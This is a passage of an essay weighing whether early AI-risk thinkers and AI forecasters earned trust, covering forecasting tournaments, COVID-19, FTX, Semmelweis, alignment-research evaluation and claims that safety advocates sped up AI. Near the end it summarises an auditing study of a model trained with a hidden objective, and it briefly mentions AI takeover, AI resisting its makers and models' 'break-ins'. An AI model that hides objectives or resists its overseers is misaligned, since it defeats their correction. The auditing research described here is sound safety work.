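Even 100 questions are too few to pick out the best individual. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* considers a tournament of 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%. Each forecast earns penalty points equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and ends with 25 points. A worse forecaster says 40% or 60% at random and ends with 26 on average, but will beat the perfect one by luck about one time in seven. If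 50 of these worse forecasters enter, at least one will almost certainly finish ahead of the perfect forecaster. So the person with the best short record in a large crowd is probably a good forecaster, but probably not the best one.

### Superforecasters and AI

If forecasting skill were fully general, superforecasters should have predicted AI better than people who merely knew the subject. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters as having good records over short periods, and the other group as experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

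By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. On the four about AI benchmarks and contests, progress was much faster than both groups had expected. The percentages below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
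| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the other forecasters did. If the questions were unrelated, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence in the experts' favor. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the results are closer to one observation with a likelihood ratio of about three.

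Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did not beat a simple forecast that the current trend would continue. The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more of technology in both fields, and were closer to the truth only in the field where technology moved fast. Their higher expectations seem to come at least partly from enthusiasm for their own subjects.

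Superforecasters have continued to forecast AI progress poorly. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

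So the people with the best general record were among the worst at forecasting AI. Their skill may depend on expecting the future to look much like the recent past, which usually works. By the same reasoning, people who forecast AI well because they expect rapid change may do badly in subjects where change is slow.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Matthews bases much of his trust on a different set of forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people completed a survey between the end of November 2024 and January 20, 2025, predicting how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th.

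The respondents as a group also did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill and 7 points too high on a test of programming. Their worst error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

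Cotra made the same mistake. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she predicted about $17 billion and "completely bombed" the revenue question. She had multiplied the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which was probably too low, by a growth rate. With a friend's estimate of $6.4 billion, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion. She was also somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks. Her errors don't fit the boldness explanation very well, because someone who believed every exciting claim about AI would not have underestimated revenue by so much.

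Third out of 421 is impressive, but Matthews claims more than it shows when he says these two forecasters were a lot closer to right "than the rest of us". Most people in the survey belonged to the same circles or shared their outlook. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction above 10%. So the survey mostly compares people who take AI very seriously with one another.

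Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Respondents' long-term expectations for AI had almost no bearing on how well they predicted the next twelve months.

The same forecasters have since underestimated AI progress. Cotra made new predictions in January 2026, and by March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which calls those about software "much too conservative". In August she checked ten tasks for *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had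 predicted. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $520 billion in AI investment in 2026 was also too low, since actual spending was heading for 25–35% more. His revenue forecast looked worse. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation that the AI model Claude carried out for its writer in March, calls revenue his clearest miss, because he had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. But Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Aschenbrenner meant a single company, so he was still too optimistic, but by less than his graders believed.

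*AI 2027*, the scenario that Scott Alexander helped to write, erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, or 58% to 84% with other ways of averaging. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90%. This is remarkably good for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the leading company.

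Hardly any of these forecasters were early movers, though.

- Cotra began her career in 2016, and her best-known work on AI timelines dates from 2020.
- Wildeford was in the effective altruism movement early, but as a sceptic. In 2013, under his earlier name of Peter Hurford, he published an essay arguing that donors should distrust speculative causes such as reducing existential risk.
- Aschenbrenner was 22 in June 2024, according to Stock Alarm's *Situational Awareness, Two Years Later* (2026), so he was about 13 when Matthews went to the conference.
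- Todd is a borderline case. He co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2011, but it made AI its top priority only later.
- Alexander was an early mover. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published his first well-known AI forecast in 2021.

These results support trusting a community that attracted and trained good forecasters of AI. They provide little evidence about Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the others who warned early about AI risk, most of whom have not entered a comparable contest. Wildeford's case is slight evidence against step 4, because he was wrong in 2013 by the argument's standards, yet its supporters now cite his forecasts.

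### COVID-19 and FTX

Two events in other fields come up whenever people argue about the community's judgment, one as its triumph and the other as its disgrace.

In February 2020, many rationalists were preparing for Covid by stocking up on food, cancelling trips and telling their friends to do the same, while much of the press was still warning people not to panic. The best-remembered post is Jacob Falkovich's "Seeing the Smoke", from the end of that month. He compared the public to people in an experiment who sit in a room filling with smoke because nobody else has got up. The American government declared a national emergency about two weeks later.

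Critics reply that this was early only by the standards of the general public. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on January 30, and American share prices fell by about 11% in the week Falkovich's post appeared, so epidemiologists and many investors had noticed too. Some rationalists were worried in January, but any large online community would have had some worried members.

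Alexander's own account, "A Failure, But Not of Prediction" (2020), is more modest than his admirers'. He thought few people could have known in February how bad the pandemic would be. In his view, those who did well had noticed that even a 10% chance of disaster was worth preparing for. He also pointed out that on February 20, superforecasters had given only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, as there turned out to be.

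The superforecasters made the same kind of error about the virus as they later made about AI. The virus and AI both grew exponentially and looked small until shortly before they became very large. The habit of taking exponential growth seriously when doing so still looks silly may be what carried over from AI to COVID-19. That habit is valuable, but it is narrower than good judgment, and it misleads people when growth stops.

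A correct early prediction about the pandemic didn't guarantee good judgment even on later questions about the pandemic. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, predicted in February 2020 that China's outbreak would soon level off at about 3,250 deaths, and the official count in mid-March was almost exactly that. In July he predicted that COVID-19 in the United States would be finished within four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. Reported deaths passed 170,000 in August and eventually exceeded a million.

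The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, counts against the community's judgment. He was an effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors, and his FTX Future Fund paid for a good deal of work on AI risk. FTX failed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Aschenbrenner was on the Future Fund's small staff, which resigned as the company collapsed.

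Within days, Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the threat to its existence, although they were as close to it as anybody could be. He therefore doubted their ability to foresee threats to all of humanity, which are more distant and far more complex.

Effective altruists can reasonably reply that professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and Singapore's Temasek put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX and missed the fraud too. Detecting fraud is a specialised skill that Kahneman and Klein think even auditors may lack. On this view, there was no more reason to expect AI researchers to catch Bankman-Fried than to catch Bernard Madoff.

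However, some of them had information that the investors lacked. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leading effective altruists about his conduct years before the collapse. They complained of recklessness and dishonesty, not stolen deposits, but that should have prompted some caution. Even people who didn't suspect fraud could have sensibly guessed that there was a 10% chance of losing a donor like this in any given year, because cryptocurrency exchanges had failed before. Alexander praised people for acting on a 10% chance of a pandemic, but many in the same movement didn't act on a similar chance of losing a major donor, when acting would have meant questioning a friend and turning down his money.

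Neither episode should change a reader's view very much. Suppose a group with good general judgment had a 50% chance of raising an early alarm about COVID-19, and an ordinary group of clever people online had a 20% chance. Suppose also that 80% of good groups and 95% of ordinary ones would have missed the danger at FTX. These numbers are invented, but FTX should count for less than COVID-19 because almost everybody missed the danger there. The likelihood ratios are 2.5 for COVID-19 and about 0.84 for FTX, and their product is about 2.1. A reader who began with a 10% credence that the community had unusually good general judgment would end at about 19%.

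### Experts outside their field

"Epistemic Trespassing", a 2019 paper in *Mind* by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, describes experts who are too sure that their ability carries over and pass judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. They may not know the relevant evidence, or may know it but lack the skill to interpret it. Success in their own field makes the problem worse, because they are used to being right and know too little about the new field to notice their mistakes.

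Linus Pauling is the classic case. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for his work on the chemical bond. In 1949 he and his colleagues had correctly traced sickle-cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the first time anyone had explained a disease by a defect in a particular molecule.

From 1970 Linus Pauling argued that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, and later that they prolong the lives of people with cancer. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying patients who took the vitamin had lived on average more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from earlier records. But the comparison was unreliable, because doctors may have judged the two groups untreatable at different stages of the disease. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials and found no benefit in either. Pauling disputed both results and never changed his mind.

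Pauling was just as intelligent when he worked on cancer, but the feedback was less decisive than in his earlier work on DNA. In early 1953 he published a three-stranded structure for DNA that was badly wrong. Within months James Watson and Francis Crick published the correct one, and Pauling accepted it. Chemistry and X-ray images could settle that dispute quickly. In cancer medicine he relied on a weak comparison, and he could always find a reason why the next trial hadn't been a fair test.

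Ballantyne doesn't think people should simply stay in their own fields. Many important questions are what he calls "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence and methods from several fields. The chance of an AI catastrophe is one such question. It depends on how neural networks learn, how companies compete and how governments behave in a crisis, so everyone who estimates it is trespassing on a field outside their own. That includes Hinton and LeCun, whose prize was for machine learning.

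The early movers also have a defence that Pauling lacked. He overrode cancer specialists who had evidence from trials. The early movers had no specialists to override, since Karnofsky looked for specialists in AI risk around 2013 and found none. But that defence no longer applies to many questions. In 2026, people study full time how export controls work, how AI affects wages and how to secure a data centre. Without having changed at all, a writer who was a pioneer on AI risk in 2008 can now be an outsider on chip policy, a field with its own specialists.

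### From next year's models to long-run risk and policy

For forecasts of what AI will do in the next year or two, anyone can check recent scores in the same subject instead of guessing whether an old success carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with more weight given to the forecasters who do best. But it calls extending this method to long-range questions an open problem.

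The persuasion tournament is the only direct test so far of whether accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. Its organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about the year 2100 as inaccurate ones.

A weak relation could still exist, though a strong one would probably have shown up. If 38 questions measure skill about as well as the Good Judgment Project's questions did, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people. More questions will resolve in 2030.

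In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's estimates. The people most worried about AI had made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so their short-run results can't show whether they are right about the long run.

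One study suggests that long-range judgment isn't always hopeless. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both are slow-moving questions that look much alike, and nobody can say in advance which one the question of AI catastrophe resembles.

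The best evidence on policy compares the same person's record on technology and on politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay that had come true by May 2026, and eight about politics and economics that had failed. Aschenbrenner had wrongly expected the AI laboratories to merge voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions, democracies to form a coalition and export controls to tighten. Dubach chose which predictions to count, so the even split means little. But the division between subjects is striking, and Dubach explains it much as Kahneman and Klein would, because computing power and investment follow regular curves, unlike coalitions and elections.

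*AI 2027* shows a milder version of the same pattern. It did well on coding and company revenue. For mid-2026, it predicted that China's government would be consolidating the country's AI projects and that the leading American company would be greatly improving its security. By August, its authors saw no sign of the first and doubted the second. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care.

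A wrong prediction about technology can also undermine policy advice that depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lock down its laboratories because he expected freely available models to fade and secret methods to give America a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness, a two year scorecard* (2026) marks that prediction wrong, since the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind by mid-2026. A commenter objected that they were much further behind, and that investors clearly still believed in the lead. The author conceded that the margin wasn't huge, but replied that if a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, locking up the original only delays the rival.

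## Does seeing a problem early show an ability to solve it?

Someone could forecast perfectly what AI will do next year and still not know how to make it safe. People who cite the early movers' foresight often want more from them than forecasts, such as a research programme to fund or a law to support. That takes three different abilities: noticing a problem, solving it technically, and choosing a strategy for researchers, companies and governments.

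Noticing a problem takes imagination and a willingness to follow an argument to an odd conclusion despite ridicule. One person can do it without money or staff. Feedback is slow. For example, someone who warned about AI in 2005 waited about fifteen years to learn that AI would matter. But a mistaken warning usually has minor consequences, so a person can issue several.

Technical work has to produce methods that other people can use. In alignment, those methods must keep working on systems far more capable than any researchers can test today. That is why evhub was very worried about the future despite calling most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document.

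A strategist has to guess how a rival company, an investor or a minister will react to a warning about AI, and some of them will take it as a reason to pursue the technology. Nobody can rerun the 2010s with a different strategy to see whether it would have worked better.

### A doctor who was right

Ignaz Semmelweis is the standard example of how widely a person's ability to see a problem early can differ from their ability to solve it. In 1846 he became an assistant in one of two maternity clinics at Vienna's General Hospital. Doctors and medical students staffed his clinic, and midwives staffed the other. Over the previous six years, about 10% of mothers had died in the doctors' clinic, compared with about 4% in the midwives' clinic. The main cause of death was childbed fever.

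Semmelweis eliminated explanations one at a time. Overcrowding couldn't be the cause, because the midwives' clinic was more crowded. He had the doctors copy the midwives' delivery position and persuaded the priest to stop ringing a bell on his way to the dying, in case it frightened the patients. Neither change helped. Then, in March 1847, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Doctors and students often went straight from autopsies to deliveries, while midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands, and in May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In April, 18% of mothers in his clinic had died. From June to August about 2% did, and in 1848 the rate was about 1.3% in both clinics.

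Semmelweis noticed the problem and found a remedy that worked, but he came to believe, wrongly, that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever. The cause is bacteria, which Louis Pasteur identified in 1879. Healthy people can carry these bacteria in their throats, and Semmelweis's theory gave doctors no reason to guard against that.

Semmelweis was very bad at persuading other doctors. He left it to friends to announce his findings, and many doctors learned only that he blamed corpses, so those who had seen childbed fever in hospitals without autopsies thought they could refute him. He left Vienna abruptly in 1850 and didn't publish his book until 1861. When it was poorly received, he wrote open letters accusing leading obstetricians of murder. He died in an asylum in 1865, before most of the profession accepted his advice. His opponents also had many bad reasons for rejecting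 it, and a more tactful man might have failed too. But he could count deaths every month to see whether washing with chlorine worked, and he had no comparable way to find out that his approach to persuading people didn't.

One case can prove that a person may be right about a fact and still fail to solve the problem, but it can't show how often this happens. Suppose skill at noticing problems and skill at strategy have a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for such different abilities. Among people two standard deviations above average at noticing, about one in eight would still be below average at strategy. Even with a correlation that strong, there would be many people like Semmelweis, who is famous because his story is so bitter. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina's success makes a less dramatic story. In 1974 they worked out that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would deplete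 the ozone layer. They argued publicly for a ban, and in 1987 governments agreed to start phasing the gases out.

### Judging alignment research

Alignment researchers have a measure like Semmelweis's monthly death count for only part of their work. When Anthropic studied whether AI could automate alignment research, it chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception. It contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, where no benchmark exists and human judges can miss mistakes.

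In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) made it clearer how flawed that judgment is. The paper tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, which first required human verdicts. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair, who had taken no part in the first researcher's discussion.

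Before the discussions, the researchers' judgments matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they matched in 49% of all 353 comparisons and in 68% of the 65 where the first researcher felt strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that researchers agree on 77% of these pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human verdicts 60% of the time.

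A simple model translates agreement into accuracy. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with this probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. Both accuracy estimates are too high if researchers make the same mistakes, as people trained in one small field may well do. Most obstetricians in 1850 would have agreed that Semmelweis was wrong, so agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right. The study measures only agreement, because nobody carried out the proposed projects.

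Each researcher also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, according to a calculation by a reader of *TASTE*. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the text. But more reading time wouldn't remove the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

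The most experienced of the ten researchers had worked in the field for four years, so none of them can have been an early mover, and the study can't test whether early movers judge research any better. It does, however, show how little feedback anyone gets. If specialists can't usually agree on which of two short projects is better, a famous person's preference for one research programme over another is weak evidence, however early that person saw the danger.

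MIRI's staff, for example, worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an ideal reasoner would believe and do. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo describes this as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. A commenter who had contributed the main result of one of the field's papers disagreed. He thought agent foundations had little to do with the AI systems companies are building and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

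### The best strategist, and five mistakes

People who know Yudkowsky's work well also disagree about his strategy. Their best exchange took place in November 2025 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). In 2016 Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, which is part of agent foundations. When asked why, he would give a long argument linking decision theory to control over an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was.

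Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but thinks that widespread deference to him did harm by leading the field to put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build superhuman AI. Copying makes it more likely that everyone neglects the same approach. In a hypothetical group of twenty people who each have a 30% chance of trying persuasion, the chance that nobody tries it is less than 0.1% if they choose independently, but 70% if nineteen of them copy the twentieth. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some deference is unavoidable, and mostly wants people to admit to it.

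Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose 1998 proposal for digital money was a forerunner of Bitcoin, found the praise of Yudkowsky's strategy strange. He listed five mistakes:

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building a safe AI first, and worried too little that this would inspire others to build one.
- He thought a small team could win that race even with the extra burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected research to go faster than it did. Decision theory, on which he worked himself, is still far from solved some 16 years later.
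- He wrote very confidently and didn't push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He still concentrates on takeover by a misaligned AI and neglects many other dangers.

Dai says these mistakes seemed obvious to him at the time and that he argued against them in posts and comments. His list is better evidence than most criticism of Yudkowsky because anyone can look up those objections, and hindsight can't explain objections made before the event. The faith in small teams looks especially bad now that the leading companies spend tens of billions of dollars. The complaint about takeover is more debatable, since it holds only if the other dangers are comparably serious.

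Dai then distinguished two skills that admirers tend to confuse. He thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining the strategic background, such as why an AI might resist its makers. Picking a direction for the whole field is a different skill, because it requires thinking of every crucial consideration and weighing them all sensibly. Dai thinks people were right to learn from Yudkowsky's explanations but should not have adopted his plans.

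Benson-Tilsen replied that explaining the background so well is strong evidence of being good at strategy. He also thought critics were judging Yudkowsky against an imaginary, better version of his own community, when they should compare the world with one in which that community never existed. In his view, the community probably did more than anything else to create whatever chance of social victory there is. He saw no contradiction in believing that Yudkowsky was the best strategist and also received too much deference. He complained, with some justification, that Dai kept treating him as a defender of deference when his post was about its dangers.

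Another participant doubted that the world was better off for having Yudkowsky's community, because one of its main effects had been to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who could have predicted that in 2006 or 2010. Someone answered that "reality doesn't grade on a curve", so it was a strategic error even if no one could have predicted it.

Much of this dispute comes from the word "best", which ranks people without measuring how reliable their judgment is. Very few people were thinking full time about AI strategy in 2010, so the best of them could still have been wrong about most things. A ranking is useful to an employer, who has to choose somebody, but a funder deciding whether to back a plan needs to know how often such plans succeed. In Benson-Tilsen's own example, people followed the top-ranked strategist and, as he sees it, worked on the wrong thing.

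In a discussion under Ngo's essay, Dai said he believed that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. He cited a plan from about 2013, which as far as he could remember or find MIRI didn't clearly retract until much later, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo replied that the plan would have failed gracefully, because it began with solving agent foundations and the team would have got stuck on the mathematics before it could build anything dangerous. Favoring strategies that fail gracefully is sensible when nobody can tell which will work, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

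### Did the early movers make the danger worse?

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj argues that people who feared AI helped to build it. The essay makes three main accusations. Christiano and Amodei co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turned language models into helpful assistants. A small group of effective altruists discovered that language models improve predictably as they grow, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. And Amodei pressed OpenAI to scale up its models, then left and co-founded Anthropic, which built more. But henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

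The research papers support the first accusation in part. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) has six authors, among them Christiano, Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. They had people compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a network to predict which clip a person would prefer, and then trained the agent to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage. The motive was also the one henryaj describes, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) developed the same idea into a research programme for alignment. But "co-invented" goes too far, because the 2017 paper cites several earlier systems that learned from human preferences or rewards, one of them from 2012. Its contribution was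 to make the idea work with deep neural networks.

The story about scaling also needs correcting. OpenAI's paper on scaling laws appeared in January 2020, and its first and last authors, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, but researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. Google was also spending millions on language models at the time, though the essay doubts that anyone else was. A 2020 estimate put a single training run of the largest version of Google's T5 model at more than $1.3 million. In February 2020, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion, so OpenAI increased model size tenfold in a race that had already started.

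henryaj's account of Amodei's role relies on the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer while many colleagues were sceptical. His name comes last on the GPT-3 paper, which usually indicates a senior role. Amanda Askell, whom Matthews met in 2015, is also an author.

The essay is least fair about Claude. It mentions that Anthropic privately shared an early version before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as if this showed haste. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic did hold Claude back, though for less than a year, and released it publicly in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT.

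henryaj compares all this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to keep it secret, and urged the United States to act only when he feared a German bomb. The essay suggests that people worried about AI should have tried secrecy for longer. But Szilard's secrecy failed. After the discovery of fission in December 1938, he asked other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway the next spring. His fear of a German bomb also turned out to be exaggerated. The letter that he helped Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 had little evidence to offer beyond a halt in sales of Czech uranium, and Germany never came close to building one. Szilard couldn't keep the idea from others, and he then helped to start a race against a rival who was further behind than he thought.

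Ngo makes a more detailed case, and he knew many of the people involved. He traces the rise of DeepMind and OpenAI back to the early movers:

- Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund became an early backer.
- Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so somebody other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI in response to worries about AI risk.
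- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a board seat for Karnofsky. Donors had pledged $1 billion, so this looked like a 3% contribution. But they reportedly gave only $133 million in total, which made it more than 20%. MIRI received $3.75 million that year.

Ngo especially criticizes Karnofsky for giving most of his AI safety grants to prestigious institutions, after his long wait for expert endorsement had already misled him about the risk. The OpenAI board seat gave little control. In November 2023 the board, which included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days.

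Ngo uses "jumping down the slippery slope" to describe the general mistake of deciding that an outcome is so nearly inevitable that one's own contribution hardly matters, and then becoming one of its main causes. He argues in the second part of *What just happened?* that the distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. He takes no strong position on whether AI will go well. He is more worried that people planned to advance safety faster than capability, did the opposite, and gained power by doing so. He thinks they are still doing this. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a response to his essay, quotes his list of current mistakes, which includes trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI.

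### Would others have done the same?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still stood by his reasons for working on human feedback from 2017 to 2020 and wasn't persuaded that the work had done more harm than good. He argued that the work wasn't very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. If so, OpenAI could have built something like ChatGPT without him.

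One commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* put a number on the harm, guessing that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT made such an impression because people didn't know how good language models already were, and that they would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 appeared. An estimate in the same comments was that even if ChatGPT did raise total investment by 2–5%, this would bring advanced AI forward by only one or two weeks.

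The arithmetic is reasonable, though the result sounds absurdly small. If investment doubles every year, having 2% more of it at every moment puts AI about a week and a half ahead, and having 5% more puts it nearly four weeks ahead. Diminishing returns would shrink both figures. But the estimate fails if ChatGPT changed the rate of growth. If it started a race that cut the doubling time from twelve months to ten, five doublings would take 50 months instead of 60, and AI would arrive ten months earlier. The commenters' underlying disagreement was about whether ChatGPT gave the industry a single push or made it permanently more competitive. Google's and Microsoft's hurried responses in early 2023 suggest at least some lasting increase in competition.

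*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to this defence as a whole. It argues that the downsides of speeding up AI are greater than they look, and that a merely plausible argument isn't a good enough reason to do it. Ngo objects on moral grounds. He says that if two groups are each about to do the same harmful thing, each is responsible for it, even though the other would have done it anyway.

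The other common defence is that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it had better be people who worry about it. One of Ngo's readers wrote that Anthropic has done good alignment research, probably more than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and is likely to support a pause. This defence has some merit. Anthropic published a long account of its own models' break-ins, which is more than a company with no interest in the subject would have volunteered. But every developer can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders used it against Google, and Anthropic's founders could use it against OpenAI. Each may have been right that it was safer than its rival, but the result was still three companies in a race where there might have been one. Ngo also worries that a company can use its good intentions to justify never giving up its position, because losing it would always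 seem bad for the world.

It is hard to say whether AI would have developed more slowly or more safely without these people, but their influence often had effects they hadn't wanted. Yudkowsky introduced investors to a company he now thinks should stop, and Bostrom's warnings helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Bad luck might explain one such case, but several together are evidence that the people who saw the danger first were poor at predicting how ambitious people would respond to hearing about it.

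### What the early movers have achieved

The record also has a better side, which readers debated in the comments on Matthews's essay. The first commenter in the debate accepted that the early movers had been right about AI's progress but doubted that they had done much about its risks. This reader couldn't name a breakthrough by MIRI in 25 years or by Redwood Research in five. The commenter also argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made dangerous AI familiar to everyone, and that companies would have studied their models' inner workings anyway because customers don't want a black box.

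Defenders offered interpretability research as a counterexample. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and is little evidence that a treatment will cure patients. That seems a fair description of the field's current state, though most cancer drugs were also first tested on cells in a dish.

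It is easier to check whether companies would have done this research anyway. A participant roughly counted citations of recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with every other company far behind. All these companies have customers who would prefer not to buy a black box. If commercial demand explained the research, the others should be doing a similar amount. The companies that do most of it are the ones where people worried about AI risk had the most influence from the start, so their worry probably made a difference.

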